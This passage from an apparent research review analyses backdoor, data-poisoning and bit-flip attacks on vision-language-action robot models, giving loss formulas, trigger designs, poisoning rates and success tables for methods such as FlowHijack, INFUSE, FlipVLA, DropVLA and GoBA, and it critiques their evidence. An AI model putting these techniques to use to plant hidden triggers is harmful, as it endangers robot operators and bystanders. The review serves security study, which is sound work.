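$$\mathcal L_{\text{BD}}=\mathbb E_{\tau\le 0.4}\left\|v_\theta(A^\tau,o^+,\tau)-(A^*-\epsilon)\right\|^2$$

Here $o^+$ is an observation that contains the trigger, and $A^\tau$ is the mixture of $A^*$ and noise. This is π0's own loss with a false target, restricted to the early part of the process. An and colleagues tried two kinds of false action: a fixed pose, which locks the arm in place, and the correct action plus a small constant offset, which makes the gripper narrowly miss.

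A second term penalises any difference in length between the directions predicted with and without the trigger, so that the robot moves at a normal speed. This term makes the attack harder to notice but does not improve its success rate, which stayed the same or rose slightly when the term was removed. The ordinary loss has 90% of the total weight. An attacker who can only supply demonstrations could also include the false action, but could not confine it to the early steps or add the speed term.

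An and colleagues say that the later steps amplify the early error. That is doubtful. If a scene has one correct action $A$, the ideal direction from any intermediate point is

$$\frac{A-A^\tau}{1-\tau}$$

and this leads to $A$ however far the earlier steps went astray. Later steps that worked normally would therefore undo the attack. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, changed π0's starting noise and found that the final action changed by only 16% to 38% as much. The false direction has probably spread to the later steps, perhaps because the network responds similarly at neighbouring values of $\tau$.

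An and colleagues used three kinds of trigger: a white square, the state of an object (such as an upside-down cup) and an ordinary background item (such as a potted plant). They compared the offset attack with a version of BadVLA they had adapted to π0. The table gives attack success rates.

| Trigger | Attack | Long | Goal | Object | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | BadVLA, adapted | 95.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
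| White square | FlowHijack | 86.7% | 93.1% | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Object state | BadVLA, adapted | 62.2% | 11.2% | 68.9% | 13.4% |
| Object state | FlowHijack | 64.4% | 100% | 73.1% | 91.1% |
| Background item | BadVLA, adapted | 67.1% | 11.7% | 71.1% | 15.3% |
| Background item | FlowHijack | 88.9% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |

FlowHijack has a clear advantage with the two natural triggers on LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Spatial. The two attacks are about equal on LIBERO-Object. Most of FlowHijack's figures are multiples of 1/45, which suggests about 45 trials each, too few for a small difference to be meaningful. The paper defines attack success as the share of failed tasks, but it reports 0% attack success for a control model that failed 15.6% of LIBERO-Long tasks without a trigger. The count may therefore leave out ordinary failures.

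With the natural triggers, the offset attack reduced clean success by at most 3.4 points. The backdoor could also be specific to an object's orientation. On LIBERO-Goal, an upside-down cup activated it, while an upright cup or one on its side left attack success near 10%. Anyone who turns over a cup could therefore set off the attack, even without knowing about it. An and colleagues show the attack on a physical Franka arm, but the success rates in the main text all come from simulation.

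### Whether a backdoor outlasts the user's own training

A backdoor that a publisher plants in a model has to survive any further training by the user. The evidence on whether BadVLA does so conflicts. *BadVLA* reports that attack success was still 71.2% to 100% after clean fine-tuning on a different LIBERO suite. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, found average attack success of only 31.7% on OpenVLA and 45.2% on π0.5.

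The two studies may have let the user train different layers. If the user keeps the altered layer frozen, as BadVLA's attacker does in the second stage, the backdoor is almost certain to survive because fine-tuning doesn't change that layer. FlowHijack's results fall in between. After 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, attack success for its locked-pose version fell from 100% to 67.7% on LIBERO-Goal and from 73.3% to 55.6% on LIBERO-Spatial, with most of the drop in the first 5,000 steps.

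Zhou and colleagues designed their own attack, INFUSE, to survive this training. They first fine-tuned a clean model on several datasets and measured how much each part changed. Their score combines the size of the weight changes, the same changes scaled by how strongly the loss depends on each weight, and the shift in the part's outputs. The image encoder, the projector and the language model changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the action head and the layer that reads the joint positions.

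The attacker then freezes the parts that change a lot and trains the stable parts on a mixture of clean and poisoned demonstrations. In the poisoned ones, a trigger object such as a blue mug appears in the scene and the robot performs the attacker's action. Both kinds of data use the usual training loss. Besides the data, the attacker needs control over which weights change.

In the LIBERO experiments, Zhou and colleagues planted the backdoor while training on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tasks outside the four usual suites. They then fine-tuned the model on clean data for each of those suites, as a user would. The averages below are calculated from their results for individual suites and tasks, all measured after this fine-tuning.

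| Victim and test | Untouched model | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger | Attack success, INFUSE | Attack success, BadVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96.4% | 95.0% | 3.1% | 95.3% | 31.7% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 96.8% | 90.7% | 8.2% | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv simulator | 42.7% | 40.8% | 0.7% | 91.7% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, physical Franka arm | 29.3% | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% | 36.6% |

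The first three columns of percentages are task success rates, and the attack success rates use BadVLA's corrected formula. That formula measures relative loss, which overstates the physical result. The robot failed about 70% of tasks without any trigger and about 95% with the mug. On π0.5, the backdoor also lowered clean success by about six percentage points, which a user might notice by comparing it with an untouched model.

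After clean fine-tuning, attack success was 95.3% when the injection could alter only the stable parts of the model, 42.2% when it could alter the whole model, and 10.8% when it could alter only the changeable parts. This comparison is better evidence for the method than the one with BadVLA, because BadVLA also differs in its training objective. BadVLA puts its change in the projector, one of the stable parts, so location alone can't explain why its backdoor faded.

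Zhou and colleagues' claim that INFUSE survives "arbitrary user fine-tuning" goes beyond their tests. They chose the stable parts by fine-tuning on some real recordings and the same four LIBERO suites that they later used as the user's tasks. A user who has a different robot, or who retrains the image encoder heavily, might remove more of the backdoor.

### Breaking a model with a few bits

Bit-flip attacks change a few weights by large amounts after the model is installed on the robot, whereas the attacks described so far in this section change many weights by small amounts. They build on Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips that can let a program flip bits in rows it has no permission to write to, by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows very rapidly.

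Flipping a single bit of a weight can have a large effect. Robots often use weights rounded to 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127, to save memory. The number 5 is then 00000101, and flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which stands for −123. A weight that hardly mattered becomes one of the largest in its row in magnitude.

Gao and colleagues choose the bits with a gradient. If $L$ is the attacker's loss, $w$ a weight and $\Delta$ the change that a particular flip would cause, the expected benefit of the flip is

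$$G=-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\Delta$$

The loss pushes all the action values in one fixed direction. One backward pass is enough to rank every bit of every eligible weight, and one camera frame was enough for the version of OpenVLA that outputs action tokens.

| Victim and LIBERO suite | Chosen flips | Success before | Success after | Success after random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA with action tokens, Spatial | 3 | 88% | 0% | 80% (300 flips) |
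| π0, Spatial | About 100 | 70% | 0% | About the same as before (300 flips) |
| π0, Object | 100 | 86.7% | 3.3% | 70% (100 flips) |
| π0.5, Spatial | 300 | 93.3% | 0% | 96.7% (300 flips) |

On LIBERO-Long, a single flip disabled the token model. The figure of 100 flips for π0 is approximate. In a repeat with matched starting conditions, π0 still completed 2 of 30 tasks after 100 flips, down from 18. Gao and colleagues did not establish why flow-matching models need so many more flips. Lower sensitivity per flip doesn't explain the ranking, because each flip did more first-order damage to π0.5 than to π0.

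These flips break the robot in every scene, so the operator would soon notice. Gao and colleagues also tried to add a trigger, but success without the trigger also fell to 0%. In a test on recorded images, three flips reversed the gripper command in 99% of steps and left the arm's movement almost unchanged. Gao and colleagues did not test these three flips in a running simulation.

### A backdoor made of 68 bit flips

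Without any training, *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) planted a triggered backdoor in OpenVLA-OFT and in GR00T N1.7, a flow-matching model from NVIDIA. The attack relies on two consecutive layers with a GELU function between them. GELU passes large positive values almost unchanged and reduces strongly negative ones to nearly zero.

The first 60 flips turn one channel of the first layer into a detector for the trigger, a red mug. For each image patch $t$, the channel computes

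$$z_t=w\cdot h_t+b$$

from the patch's features $h_t$. The attacker looks for flips in $w$ and $b$ that raise $z_t$ above 4.5 on at least one patch that shows the mug and push it below −5 on the background. GELU then silences the channel whenever the mug is absent. In OpenVLA-OFT the channel has 8,705 parameters of 16 bits each, or 139,280 candidate bits. The search tries each eligible one, keeps the best flip and starts again, up to 60 times. That comes to about 8.4 million trial flips, all on the attacker's own copy.

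The last 8 flips all change one weight in the second layer, which carries the detector's signal onwards. They enlarge the signal enough to disrupt the robot's actions.

Across both models and four LIBERO suites, attack success was 90.2% to 100%. The robots completed 0% to 9.9% of tasks with the mug in view, and clean task success fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. Other objects lowered task success by up to 6 points. Orange mugs caused the most false alarms on OpenVLA-OFT, where task success fell to between 65% and 83%. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also adapted BadVLA's objectives to bit flips, but attack success reached only 7.1% with the same budget.

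The two bit-flip studies used different number formats, which affects how precisely an attacker must target bits. In the 16-bit models of Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 68 random flips reduced success to zero in every condition, whereas 300 random flips hardly harmed the 8-bit models of Gao and colleagues. One flip in a 16-bit model can multiply a weight enormously, so an attacker who hits the wrong bit may break the robot and expose the attack. An 8-bit weight can't grow this way, which may make the second part of FlipVLA harder to carry out on 8-bit models. Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested that part only on 16-bit weights.

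### No memory fault on a robot yet

Neither study caused a memory fault. Zhao, Liu and colleagues changed the bits in software and report results from simulation. Gao and colleagues included a physical robot, a six-jointed arm running π0.5 that had to put a block in a bowl. A collaborator overwrote 100 weights with the values that bit flips would have produced. The arm then succeeded in 0 of 20 trials, compared with 14 of 20 before the change and 16 of 20 after 100 random changes.

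The experiment shows that corrupted weights can disable a real arm, but not that an attacker could corrupt them through the memory chips. The random control is also weak. Of the 100 chosen changes, 99 were in the layer that outputs the action and 96 reversed a sign bit, while the random changes were spread across the whole model and all bit positions. Reversing random sign bits in the output layer might have done as much damage as the chosen changes.

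Gao and colleagues cite GPUHammer, a demonstration of Rowhammer on graphics memory, which produced 8 flips across four memory banks. An attacker who needs only three flips needs fewer than that, but they must be in three particular bits, and which bits can flip depends on the chip and on where the weights are stored in it. Gao and colleagues do not claim that anyone could produce the 100 to 300 flips needed for flow-matching models. FlipVLA requires flipping 68 chosen bits, eight of them within one 16-bit number.

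### Weighing the routes

Attacks through a training service or a published checkpoint don't require an unusual hardware fault. Their main obstacle is that the victim has to choose the attacker's service or model. Operators who hire a service already accept weights they can't interpret, and BadVLA's changes are LoRA weights, so an attacker could also supply them as an adapter. A published model can reach many robots at once, but the publisher can't choose who downloads it. If the trigger is a common object such as a mug, the attacker doesn't have to visit the robot, but the user is also more likely to include the object in their own tests and discover the backdoor.

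An insider who can replace the model file has an easier task than the attacker in any of these papers. The backdoor doesn't have to survive later training, and the number of altered bits doesn't matter, because flipping fewer bits is an advantage only when each flip is hard to achieve.

Inducing memory faults is the least realistic of the four routes at present. The attacker must run a program on a computer that shares memory with the model, know the exact weights of that copy, and flip the chosen bits. The machine must also lack effective error correction and weight-integrity checks. The flips disappear when the robot reloads its weights from an intact file. The attack by Gao and colleagues produces a robot that plainly doesn't work, which someone with access to the computer could probably achieve more simply. FlipVLA produces a hidden backdoor, which is much more useful to an attacker,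 but it needs far more flips than the three that disabled the token model.

All five studies measure success mainly by whether the user's task fails. *BadVLA* leaves targeted attacks to future work. FlowHijack and INFUSE train the robot towards actions the attacker chose, but neither reports how often the robot carried them out. The TRAP patch, which changed no weights, is therefore still better evidence that an attacker can make a robot do something specific. The difference probably reflects what researchers chose to measure, because an attacker who controls training can also train the model on demonstrations of the behaviour they want.

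## Attacks that only add or change training demonstrations

An attacker who only supplies demonstrations can't choose the loss, which layers change or how long training lasts, and never sees the finished model. But closed weights don't stop this attacker, because the victim does the training. A firm that uploaded contaminated recordings to a fine-tuning service such as the Pi API could poison its own private model, although the experiments described below all used open models.

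### How poisoned episodes reach a robot

*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) names two groups who could poison robot data: organisations that publish datasets online, and individuals, such as contractors, who help collect demonstrations for someone else's model. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers an operator who fine-tunes a model on feedback and logs. An attacker who could tamper with those records would not have to publish anything.

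Users of LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics library, record demonstrations on cheap arms at home or in the laboratory and share them online. Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, cite a count of 481 community datasets with 22,900 episodes and 10.6 million frames. An attacker would have to contribute about 230 episodes, or roughly five datasets of average size, to make up 1% of the episodes.

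Bühler and Schutera write that such pools come with "no guarantee of contributor integrity". They do not describe what LeRobot checks before it accepts a dataset, and they did not test this by uploading a poisoned one. Their projection therefore estimates how much poisoned data an attacker would have to add, but does not address how easy it would be to add.

Poison in a public pool also enters the model at an earlier stage than poison in an operator's own collection. A laboratory trains the base model on the pool, and the operator then fine-tunes that model on other data, which may weaken the backdoor, as INFUSE's tests of earlier attacks suggested. The experiments below poison the last or only round of training, so they are better evidence about a contractor with access to the operator's recordings than about an anonymous contributor to a large pool.

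### How ordinary training learns a trigger

Let $\alpha$ be the poisoning rate, $\tau$ the trigger and $a^*$ the attacker's action. If poisoned and clean episodes are equally long, behaviour cloning on the mixed data minimises

$$L(\theta)=-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E_{\text{clean}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,l)\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_{\text{poisoned}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid (o,l)\oplus\tau)\big]$$

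This is the usual loss written in two parts, so the attacker doesn't have to change it. Even at a rate of 1%, all of the data that contains the trigger has false actions. A model that can recognise the trigger therefore lowers its loss by predicting $a^*$ whenever the trigger appears. This doesn't raise its loss on the clean data, which doesn't contain the trigger. The zeros at the start of every BridgeData demonstration had no trigger attached, so they caused trouble in ordinary use.

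A lower poisoning rate does not change this optimum, but it gives the poisoned episodes less influence on the weights and the model fewer examples from which to identify the trigger. A model trained on only one poisoned episode could associate the false action with the position of a cup in that recording just as easily as with the trigger.

Poisoning also works better when the false actions are predictable. Guo and colleagues compared random false movements with movements that reversed each recorded action, using the small open model SmolVLA on five physical tasks. On average, the trigger caused failure in 71.0% of trials with random movements and 90.5% with reversed ones. Success without the trigger was 75.5% and 90.8%, respectively. Random actions teach the model to act differently when the trigger appears, but not which action to take. This may be why data poisoning failed in the *BadVLA*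 experiments, which paired the trigger with random actions.

### A word that disables the arm

Bühler and Schutera poisoned SmolVLA with a trigger word and tested it on an SO-101, a low-cost arm, with one overhead camera and one on the wrist. The arm had to pick up a blue Lego brick from a random position and put it on a black square. An experienced operator recorded 400 clean episodes of 15 seconds each, 320 for training and 80 for the test set.

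Bühler and Schutera made each poisoned episode from a clean one, without using the robot. They repeated its first observation for the full length of the episode, put the word "!Imperio" in front of the instruction and replaced every action with the same fixed joint position. They trained three models, with zero, one and three poisoned episodes added to the training data. Each model attempted the task 30 times with a normal instruction and 90 times with the trigger word at the front, in the middle or at the end of the instruction.

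| Poisoned episodes, added to 320 clean ones | Success without the word | Success with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

With three poisoned episodes, a poisoning rate of 0.9%, the robot failed all 90 trials in which the instruction contained the trigger word. On the recorded test episodes, the predicted movements were far from the correct ones whenever the word was present, as expected if the model was predicting the attacker's fixed position. The word worked in all three positions in the instruction, although it always came first in the poisoned data.

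The result for one poisoned episode is harder to interpret. Bühler and Schutera describe it as a fall in success from 50% to 6.7%, but the word alone had already cut the unpoisoned model's success to 27.8%. About 22 of the 43 points are therefore not due to poisoning. The other 21 points are too many to be chance variation between trials, but they could reflect variation between training runs, because there was only one model for each amount of poison. The model with one poisoned episode also showed no sign of having learned the attacker's position. Its predicted movements on the test recordings were about as accurate with the word as without it, and its arm kept moving towards the brick but missed.

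The claim that poisoning left normal behaviour unaffected is based on 30 trials per model. With 15 successes in 30, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 33% to 67%, so a moderate drop in that rate could have gone unnoticed.

### A posture that makes the task fail

In *State Backdoor*, Guo and colleagues use the arm's starting posture as the trigger and aim only to make the robot fail. They recorded 100 physical episodes for each of five tasks, such as opening a drawer or inserting a peg, and poisoned 10% of them by pairing the trigger posture with the reversed movements described above.

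The trigger posture has to be close enough to the normal one to escape notice and different enough for the model to learn. A genetic search looks for this compromise by scoring each candidate shift of the joints with a weighted sum of three penalties. Two come from a surrogate model and measure how poorly the trigger produces the false movements and how much normal behaviour suffers. The third penalises large shifts. Guo and colleagues say they evaluated each candidate after 10,000 training steps. With 50 candidates in each of 300 rounds, that much training cannot fit into the reported search time of about two hours, so it is unclear how they scored the candidates in practice.

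On the physical SO-101, the posture caused failure in 89.5% to 98.3% of trials across five tasks and five models. The models were SmolVLA, π0, OpenVLA and two smaller robot policies without a language-model backbone, ACT and Diffusion Policy. Without the trigger, success fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. A version of BadVLA caused failure in only 54.4% to 76.2% of trials in the same physical tests, although the two attacks did about equally well in simulation. This fits Guo and colleagues' argument that lighting and viewpoint disturb a visual trigger but not a joint angle.

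Guo and colleagues don't report how an unpoisoned model performs when it starts in the trigger posture, a gap that the Imperio study's control would have closed. An arm may fail simply because it starts in an unfamiliar position. The researchers also proposed using the same mechanism as a watermark, which would let a dataset's owner prove that somebody trained on it. When they tried several candidate postures on a watermarked model, the true one drew the strongest response 97.3% of the time. This partly addresses the concern, because the model was not reacting equally to every unusual posture. The watermark faded under extensive further fine-tuning.

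Some results on LIBERO-Long look wrong, or show no effect from the attack. ACT failed 45.7% of trials with the trigger but 51.7% without it, and Diffusion Policy failed 43.2% with the trigger but 53.9% without it.

### Opening the gripper

*DropVLA* makes the robot perform one small action, such as opening the gripper while carrying something, at a moment the attacker chooses. An earlier version of the paper was titled *TabVLA*, and other papers test the attack under that name.

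Xu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA on 432 episodes of LIBERO-Spatial. In the poisoned episodes, they added a red circle to the top left corner of the image, the word "carefully" to the instruction, or both, and changed the gripper command from closed to open. This version of OpenVLA predicts eight actions at a time, so training cuts each episode into overlapping windows of eight steps. To keep those windows consistent, they changed eight gripper commands in a row.

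In the tests, the trigger appeared once the robot had lifted the object above a set height, and the attack counted as a success if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of simulated time. The table gives averages over three training runs.

| Trigger | 5% poisoned | 1.25% poisoned | 0.31% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| The word "carefully" | 100% | 66.7% | 31.2% |
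| Both | 100% | 99.7% | 98.2% |

A rate of 0.31% here means about one episode. With the circle alone, the model kept at least 98.5% of the clean model's success when the trigger was absent.

The averages for the trigger word obscure an all-or-nothing pattern across runs. The published spread at 1.25% matches two runs near 100% and one near zero, and the spread at 0.31% fits one run that mostly worked and two that did not. Whether a model learns a trigger word from very few examples may therefore depend on luck in training, which is another reason to be cautious about Imperio's result from a single model with one poisoned episode.

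The circle is easy to learn because it occupies the same pixels every time, but it works less well elsewhere in the image. On the model trained with the circle alone, attack success stayed at 99.5% when Xu, Li and colleagues made the circle fainter, larger or triangular. It fell to 85.5% when they moved the circle to the bottom right and to 0.5% when they moved it to the centre. The circle in its usual place also worked on LIBERO-Goal, whose tasks the model had not seen in fine-tuning. The gripper opened in 96.3% of the 134 trials in which the robot had lifted an object, compared with 0.7% for the word.

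A physical object changes position in the image when the camera or robot moves. On a Franka arm running π0-FAST, with a blue cube as the trigger and 4% of episodes poisoned, the attack succeeded in 20% of 200 trials. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same success rate for TabVLA, with the same arm, model, cube and number of trials. The two papers share authors, so they probably describe the same experiment.

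*AttackVLA*, a test suite for attacks on VLAs, also ran TabVLA in simulation, at a poisoning rate of 4%. The red dot trigger had a success rate of 97.0% on OpenVLA, 73.8% on SpatialVLA and 94.0% on π0-FAST, and the word trigger had a success rate of about 95% on all three. The suite counts this attack as successful if the arm stays still throughout the trial, but the attack opens the gripper, so these figures may not measure the same thing as those of Xu, Li and colleagues.

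### Drifting off course

A gripper that opens in mid-air is easy to notice. Xu, Shang and colleagues, in *SilentDrift*, instead add errors that are each too small to stand out. Their attack exploits models that output a chunk of relative movements, such as "2 millimetres to the left", from one camera reading. If poisoned training has added an offset $\delta_k$ to each of the $K$ movements, the gripper ends up off course by

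$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\delta_k$$

An offset of half a millimetre per step adds up to 4 millimetres after eight steps and 25 after fifty. The model takes no new image during the chunk, so it cannot correct the error until the next one. According to *DropVLA*'s review of the attack, the drift occurs as the gripper approaches an object, when a few millimetres can determine whether it closes on the object.

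To avoid a visible jolt, Xu, Shang and colleagues shape the offset with a function called smootherstep:

$$s(u)=6u^5-15u^4+10u^3$$

It rises from 0 to 1 as $u$ does, and its slope and curvature are zero at both ends, so the false movement starts and stops without a sudden change in speed. The errors accumulate only because each movement is relative to the previous one. In the Imperio experiment, SmolVLA outputs target joint positions instead, so an error in one does not carry over into the next.

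### Carrying out a task the attacker chose

GoBA, the attack by Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, uses an ordinary object as the trigger and makes the robot manipulate it. The main test used a box with a toxic-material label. Human operators steered the simulated arm to pick up the box and put it on the right side of the table, but each recording kept the instruction for the usual task. These recordings made up 10% of the training data. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues counted full successes separately from trials in which the robot went for the box but failed to deliver it. The averages below cover the four LIBERO suites.

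| Model | Untouched model, user's task | Poisoned model without the box, user's task | With the box: delivered as the attacker wanted | With the box: tried and failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2% | 94.9% | 97.0% | 3.0% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 79.6% | 58.4% | 37.2% |

OpenVLA nearly always went for the box, so it had learned the trigger about as well as π0 but was worse at carrying out the movements. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues note that the attack works better on flow-matching models, but π0 was also better at the ordinary tasks, and testing one model of each type can't show which difference explains the result. Further tests on OpenVLA also suggest that its difficulty was with the movements. When the trigger was a knife, which the human operators had found hard to grasp, the robot completed the attacker's task in only 25.6% of trials and tried but failed in 59.0%.

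The trigger can be inconspicuous. A packet of biscuits shrunk to a thousandth of its volume worked about as well as a full-size one, but a model trained with one size mostly did not respond to the others. Packaging mattered more than size, and plain white packaging raised full success from 62.3% to 77.3%. Extra packets interfered with the attack, and with three on the table the robot completed the attacker's task in 27.2% of trials. *GoBA* has no physical test. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, provides some independent support. It shows its own simulated run in which a GoBA model carries off the labelled box, but only as an illustration.

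In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues introduce BackdoorVLA, an attack triggered by an object combined with a phrase. In simulation, the object is a popcorn container and the phrase is "\*magic\*". The attack replaces the actions in 4% of the demonstrations with a long sequence taken from elsewhere in the same benchmark. A trial counts as a success only if the robot carries out that sequence.

| Model | Object and phrase | Phrase only | Object only |
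|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 75.4% | 86.4% | 50.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 51.6% | 58.7% | 46.8% |
| π0-FAST | 48.2% | 55.0% | 41.5% |

Another table in the paper gives 43.2% for π0-FAST under what appear to be the same conditions. Results also varied greatly between suites. The combined trigger averaged 81.5% across the three models on LIBERO-Object and 28.1% on LIBERO-Long, where tasks have several stages.

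The phrase worked better than the object on every model, whereas *DropVLA* found a visual mark far more reliable than a word when little data was poisoned. But the two visual triggers are hardly comparable, because a red circle at fixed pixels is much easier to recognise than a container that the camera sees from changing angles. *DropVLA*'s word also did as well as its circle at a 5% poisoning rate, which is close to the rate used here.

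Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that a backdoor can teach a model actions beyond its original abilities. Their simulated experiments don't test this, because each target sequence comes from the benchmark's own recordings. The model was already being trained on similar sequences, so it mainly had to learn when to perform the target one. *GoBA* tests a new behaviour better, because its operators recorded a task that the clean data did not contain.

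BackdoorVLA has the better evidence from physical tests. On the Franka arm with π0-FAST, the trigger, a blue cube plus the phrase, made the robot put a piece of fried chicken in the rubbish bin or, in a second poisoned model, on a plate. The attack succeeded 50% of the time on average across the two models, in tests of 200 trials. That is close to the robot's 60% success rate on normal tasks without the trigger. The TRAP patch, the strongest physical attack described earlier, succeeded in only about a third of its trials.

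GoBA used 10% poisoned data and BackdoorVLA used 4%, so their success rates don't show which attack is stronger. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports better results at 1% than the attacks it was compared with, but its method also changes how the model is fine-tuned.

### Did the attacks use only data?

All five attacks with results above are compatible with the victim's ordinary loss, but the experiments often gave the attacker some extra help.

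Of these attacks, GoBA was tested under conditions closest to its own threat model. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues followed the published training recipes and used no surrogate, but they recorded the false demonstrations in the victim's own scenes, with the victim's own instructions. This overlap seems to matter, because when they cut the poisoning rate to 1%, only half of the tasks had a poisoned demonstration, and the trigger worked only in those tasks. A contributor who doesn't know which tasks the operator's robot will be given can't count on the backdoor working in them. The survey by Li, Yin and colleagues concludes from GoBA that sparse false recordings in "massive datasets" can hijack a robot, but GoBA's experiments used small fine-tuning sets in which the attacker had covered the tasks.

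BackdoorVLA's results are closer to a best case for the attacker. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that longer training first strengthened the backdoor and then weakened it, so they chose the training length separately for each model. They also used the LoRA adapter size that gave the best results. An attacker who controls only the data would have to accept the operator's choices. The paper's printed loss adds the average losses on clean and poisoned data without weighting them by $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Training with that loss would give the poisoned 4% of the data as much influence as the other 96% and would require control of training, but the description suggests ordinary training on the mixed set. The paper also classes every earlier VLA backdoor as data poisoning, including BadVLA, whose attacker rewrites the loss.

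In the DropVLA experiments, the attacker changed exactly as many consecutive commands as the victim model predicts at once, although the threat model gives the attacker no access to the training code. Changing a longer stretch might remove the need to know this number. A bigger concern is that Xu, Li and colleagues turned off image augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring that developers commonly use in training. Cropping would shift the circle's position from one image to the next, which might make it harder to learn or teach the model to respond to it in more places. The study tested neither possibility.

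State Backdoor needs a surrogate model to choose the trigger posture. A poor match between surrogate and victim does little harm, since attack success stayed between 89.1% and 90.3% with all five surrogates Guo and colleagues tested. They also assume that every victim model receives the robot's joint angles. The original OpenVLA does not, and they do not explain how it detected the posture.

Imperio used no surrogate, but Bühler and Schutera first trained a shared model on the clean episodes and introduced the poison only when they continued training on the mixed sets. An operator who regularly adds new recordings to a working model would create this order without the attacker's help. The experiment doesn't establish what three poisoned episodes would do to a model trained on all the data at once.

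### Who presents the trigger

| Attack | What somebody must do when the robot is running |
|---|---|
| Imperio | Put the word in the instruction |
| State Backdoor | Set the arm's joints before the task starts |
| DropVLA, simulated | Add a mark to the camera image while the robot is carrying something |
| DropVLA, physical | Place a cube where it stood in the poisoned recordings |
| GoBA | Put the right object, in the right size, within the camera's view |
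| BackdoorVLA | Place an object and add a phrase to the instruction |

Someone other than the person who poisoned the data can present the trigger, and may know nothing about the attack. If the trigger is the word "carefully", a user could easily add it to an instruction. If it is a product in a particular package, a delivery could bring it to the robot. With a trigger this common, the attacker loses control over when the attack happens.

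An attacker who can write the robot's instructions can often misuse it without a backdoor, by telling it to do something else. A trigger word is more useful when the attacker can insert only a harmless-looking word, or when someone reviews the instructions.

The maintenance technician in *State Backdoor* has legitimate access to the arm and doesn't need to put a foreign object on the table. But the attacker must be able to set the arm's posture before every task they want to spoil, or leave the robot with a false default position. Guo and colleagues reply that a visual trigger in a closed factory would also need help from authorised staff. Their argument is fair for a cube or a printed mark, but less so for an object that arrives with the goods.

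DropVLA's simulated attack requires the most from the person triggering it, who needs access to the camera feed and must know when the robot is holding something. The cube removes both requirements, but the attacker can no longer choose when the attack happens, and the success rate was only 20%.

BackdoorVLA's two-part trigger should make accidental activation less likely if the model responds only when both parts are present. Results in *DropVLA* suggest that one part may be enough. Its model trained on the circle and the word together opened the gripper in 100% of trials with the circle alone, and in 1% with the word alone. If a two-part backdoor behaves this way, an operator could set it off with one ordinary object, and the attacker would need only one kind of access.

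## How much poisoned data is needed, and what control of training adds

The data-only attacks described so far used between 0.3% and 10% poisoned demonstrations, with different triggers and goals. Their success rates therefore don't show how much an attacker loses by not controlling training. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang and colleagues compared attackers who each had five poisoned demonstrations in a LIBERO suite of 500 (1%), with the same trigger object and the same recordings of the attacker's task. On LIBERO-Spatial, for example, that task was to pick up a cup and set it on a plate instead of following the instruction.

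### Five poisoned demonstrations in 500

In GoBA and BackdoorVLA-VT (BackdoorVLA with its two-part trigger), the attacker only supplies data. In the new method, the attacker also controls how the model learns from the data. The table shows averages over four LIBERO suites, with 500 triggered trials in each.

| Model | Attacker's task completed: GoBA | Attacker's task completed: BackdoorVLA-VT | Attacker's task completed: new method | User's task failed: GoBA | User's task failed: untouched model, trigger in view |
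|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.7% | 10.6% | 75.3% | 94.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.2% | 16.8% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 5.8% |
| π0 | 13.3% | 17.9% | 78.3% | 73.3% | 8.7% |
| π0.5 | 13.9% | 16.6% | 80.3% | 73.9% | 5.9% |

With five demonstrations, the data-only attacks usually stopped the robot from completing the user's task but seldom made it complete the attacker's. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT nearly always moved towards the cup under all three attacks. Under GoBA, about half of all trials then failed between lifting the cup and releasing it, and under BackdoorVLA-VT, 45% failed between releasing the cup and leaving it stable on the plate. The models had learned to respond to the trigger but not to finish the movement. An attacker who only wants the robot to fail therefore needs much less poisoned data than one who wants it to do a particular task.

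Huang and colleagues ran the older attacks themselves, under conditions that were not quite equal. On OpenVLA-OFT, GoBA and BackdoorVLA-VT started from the general OpenVLA weights, while the new method started from a model that had already learned the clean tasks. This may explain part of the difference in clean success on this model, which averaged about 81% for the older attacks and 93% for the new method. On LIBERO-Long, GoBA's clean success was only 58.2%, compared with a published 94.5% for an unpoisoned model. Huang and colleagues attribute such losses to poisoning, but they did not train an unpoisoned model with the recipe they used for the older attacks. In GoBA's own experiments, clean success did not fall with ten times as much poison.

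BackdoorVLA also did far better in its original tests. On OpenVLA, Li and colleagues report that the robot completed the attacker's sequence in 61.1% of trials at a poisoning rate of 2%, 75.4% at 4% and 75.7% at 10%. The smaller amount of poison is probably not the only reason the success rate was just 10.6% at 1% in the cup task. The original targets were sequences from the benchmark, which the model was already learning, while the cup task was new. The poison also covered fewer tasks. Each LIBERO task has 50 demonstrations, so a 2% rate provides one poisoned demonstration per task, whereas a 1% rate provides five for a suite of ten tasks and leaves half of them without any.

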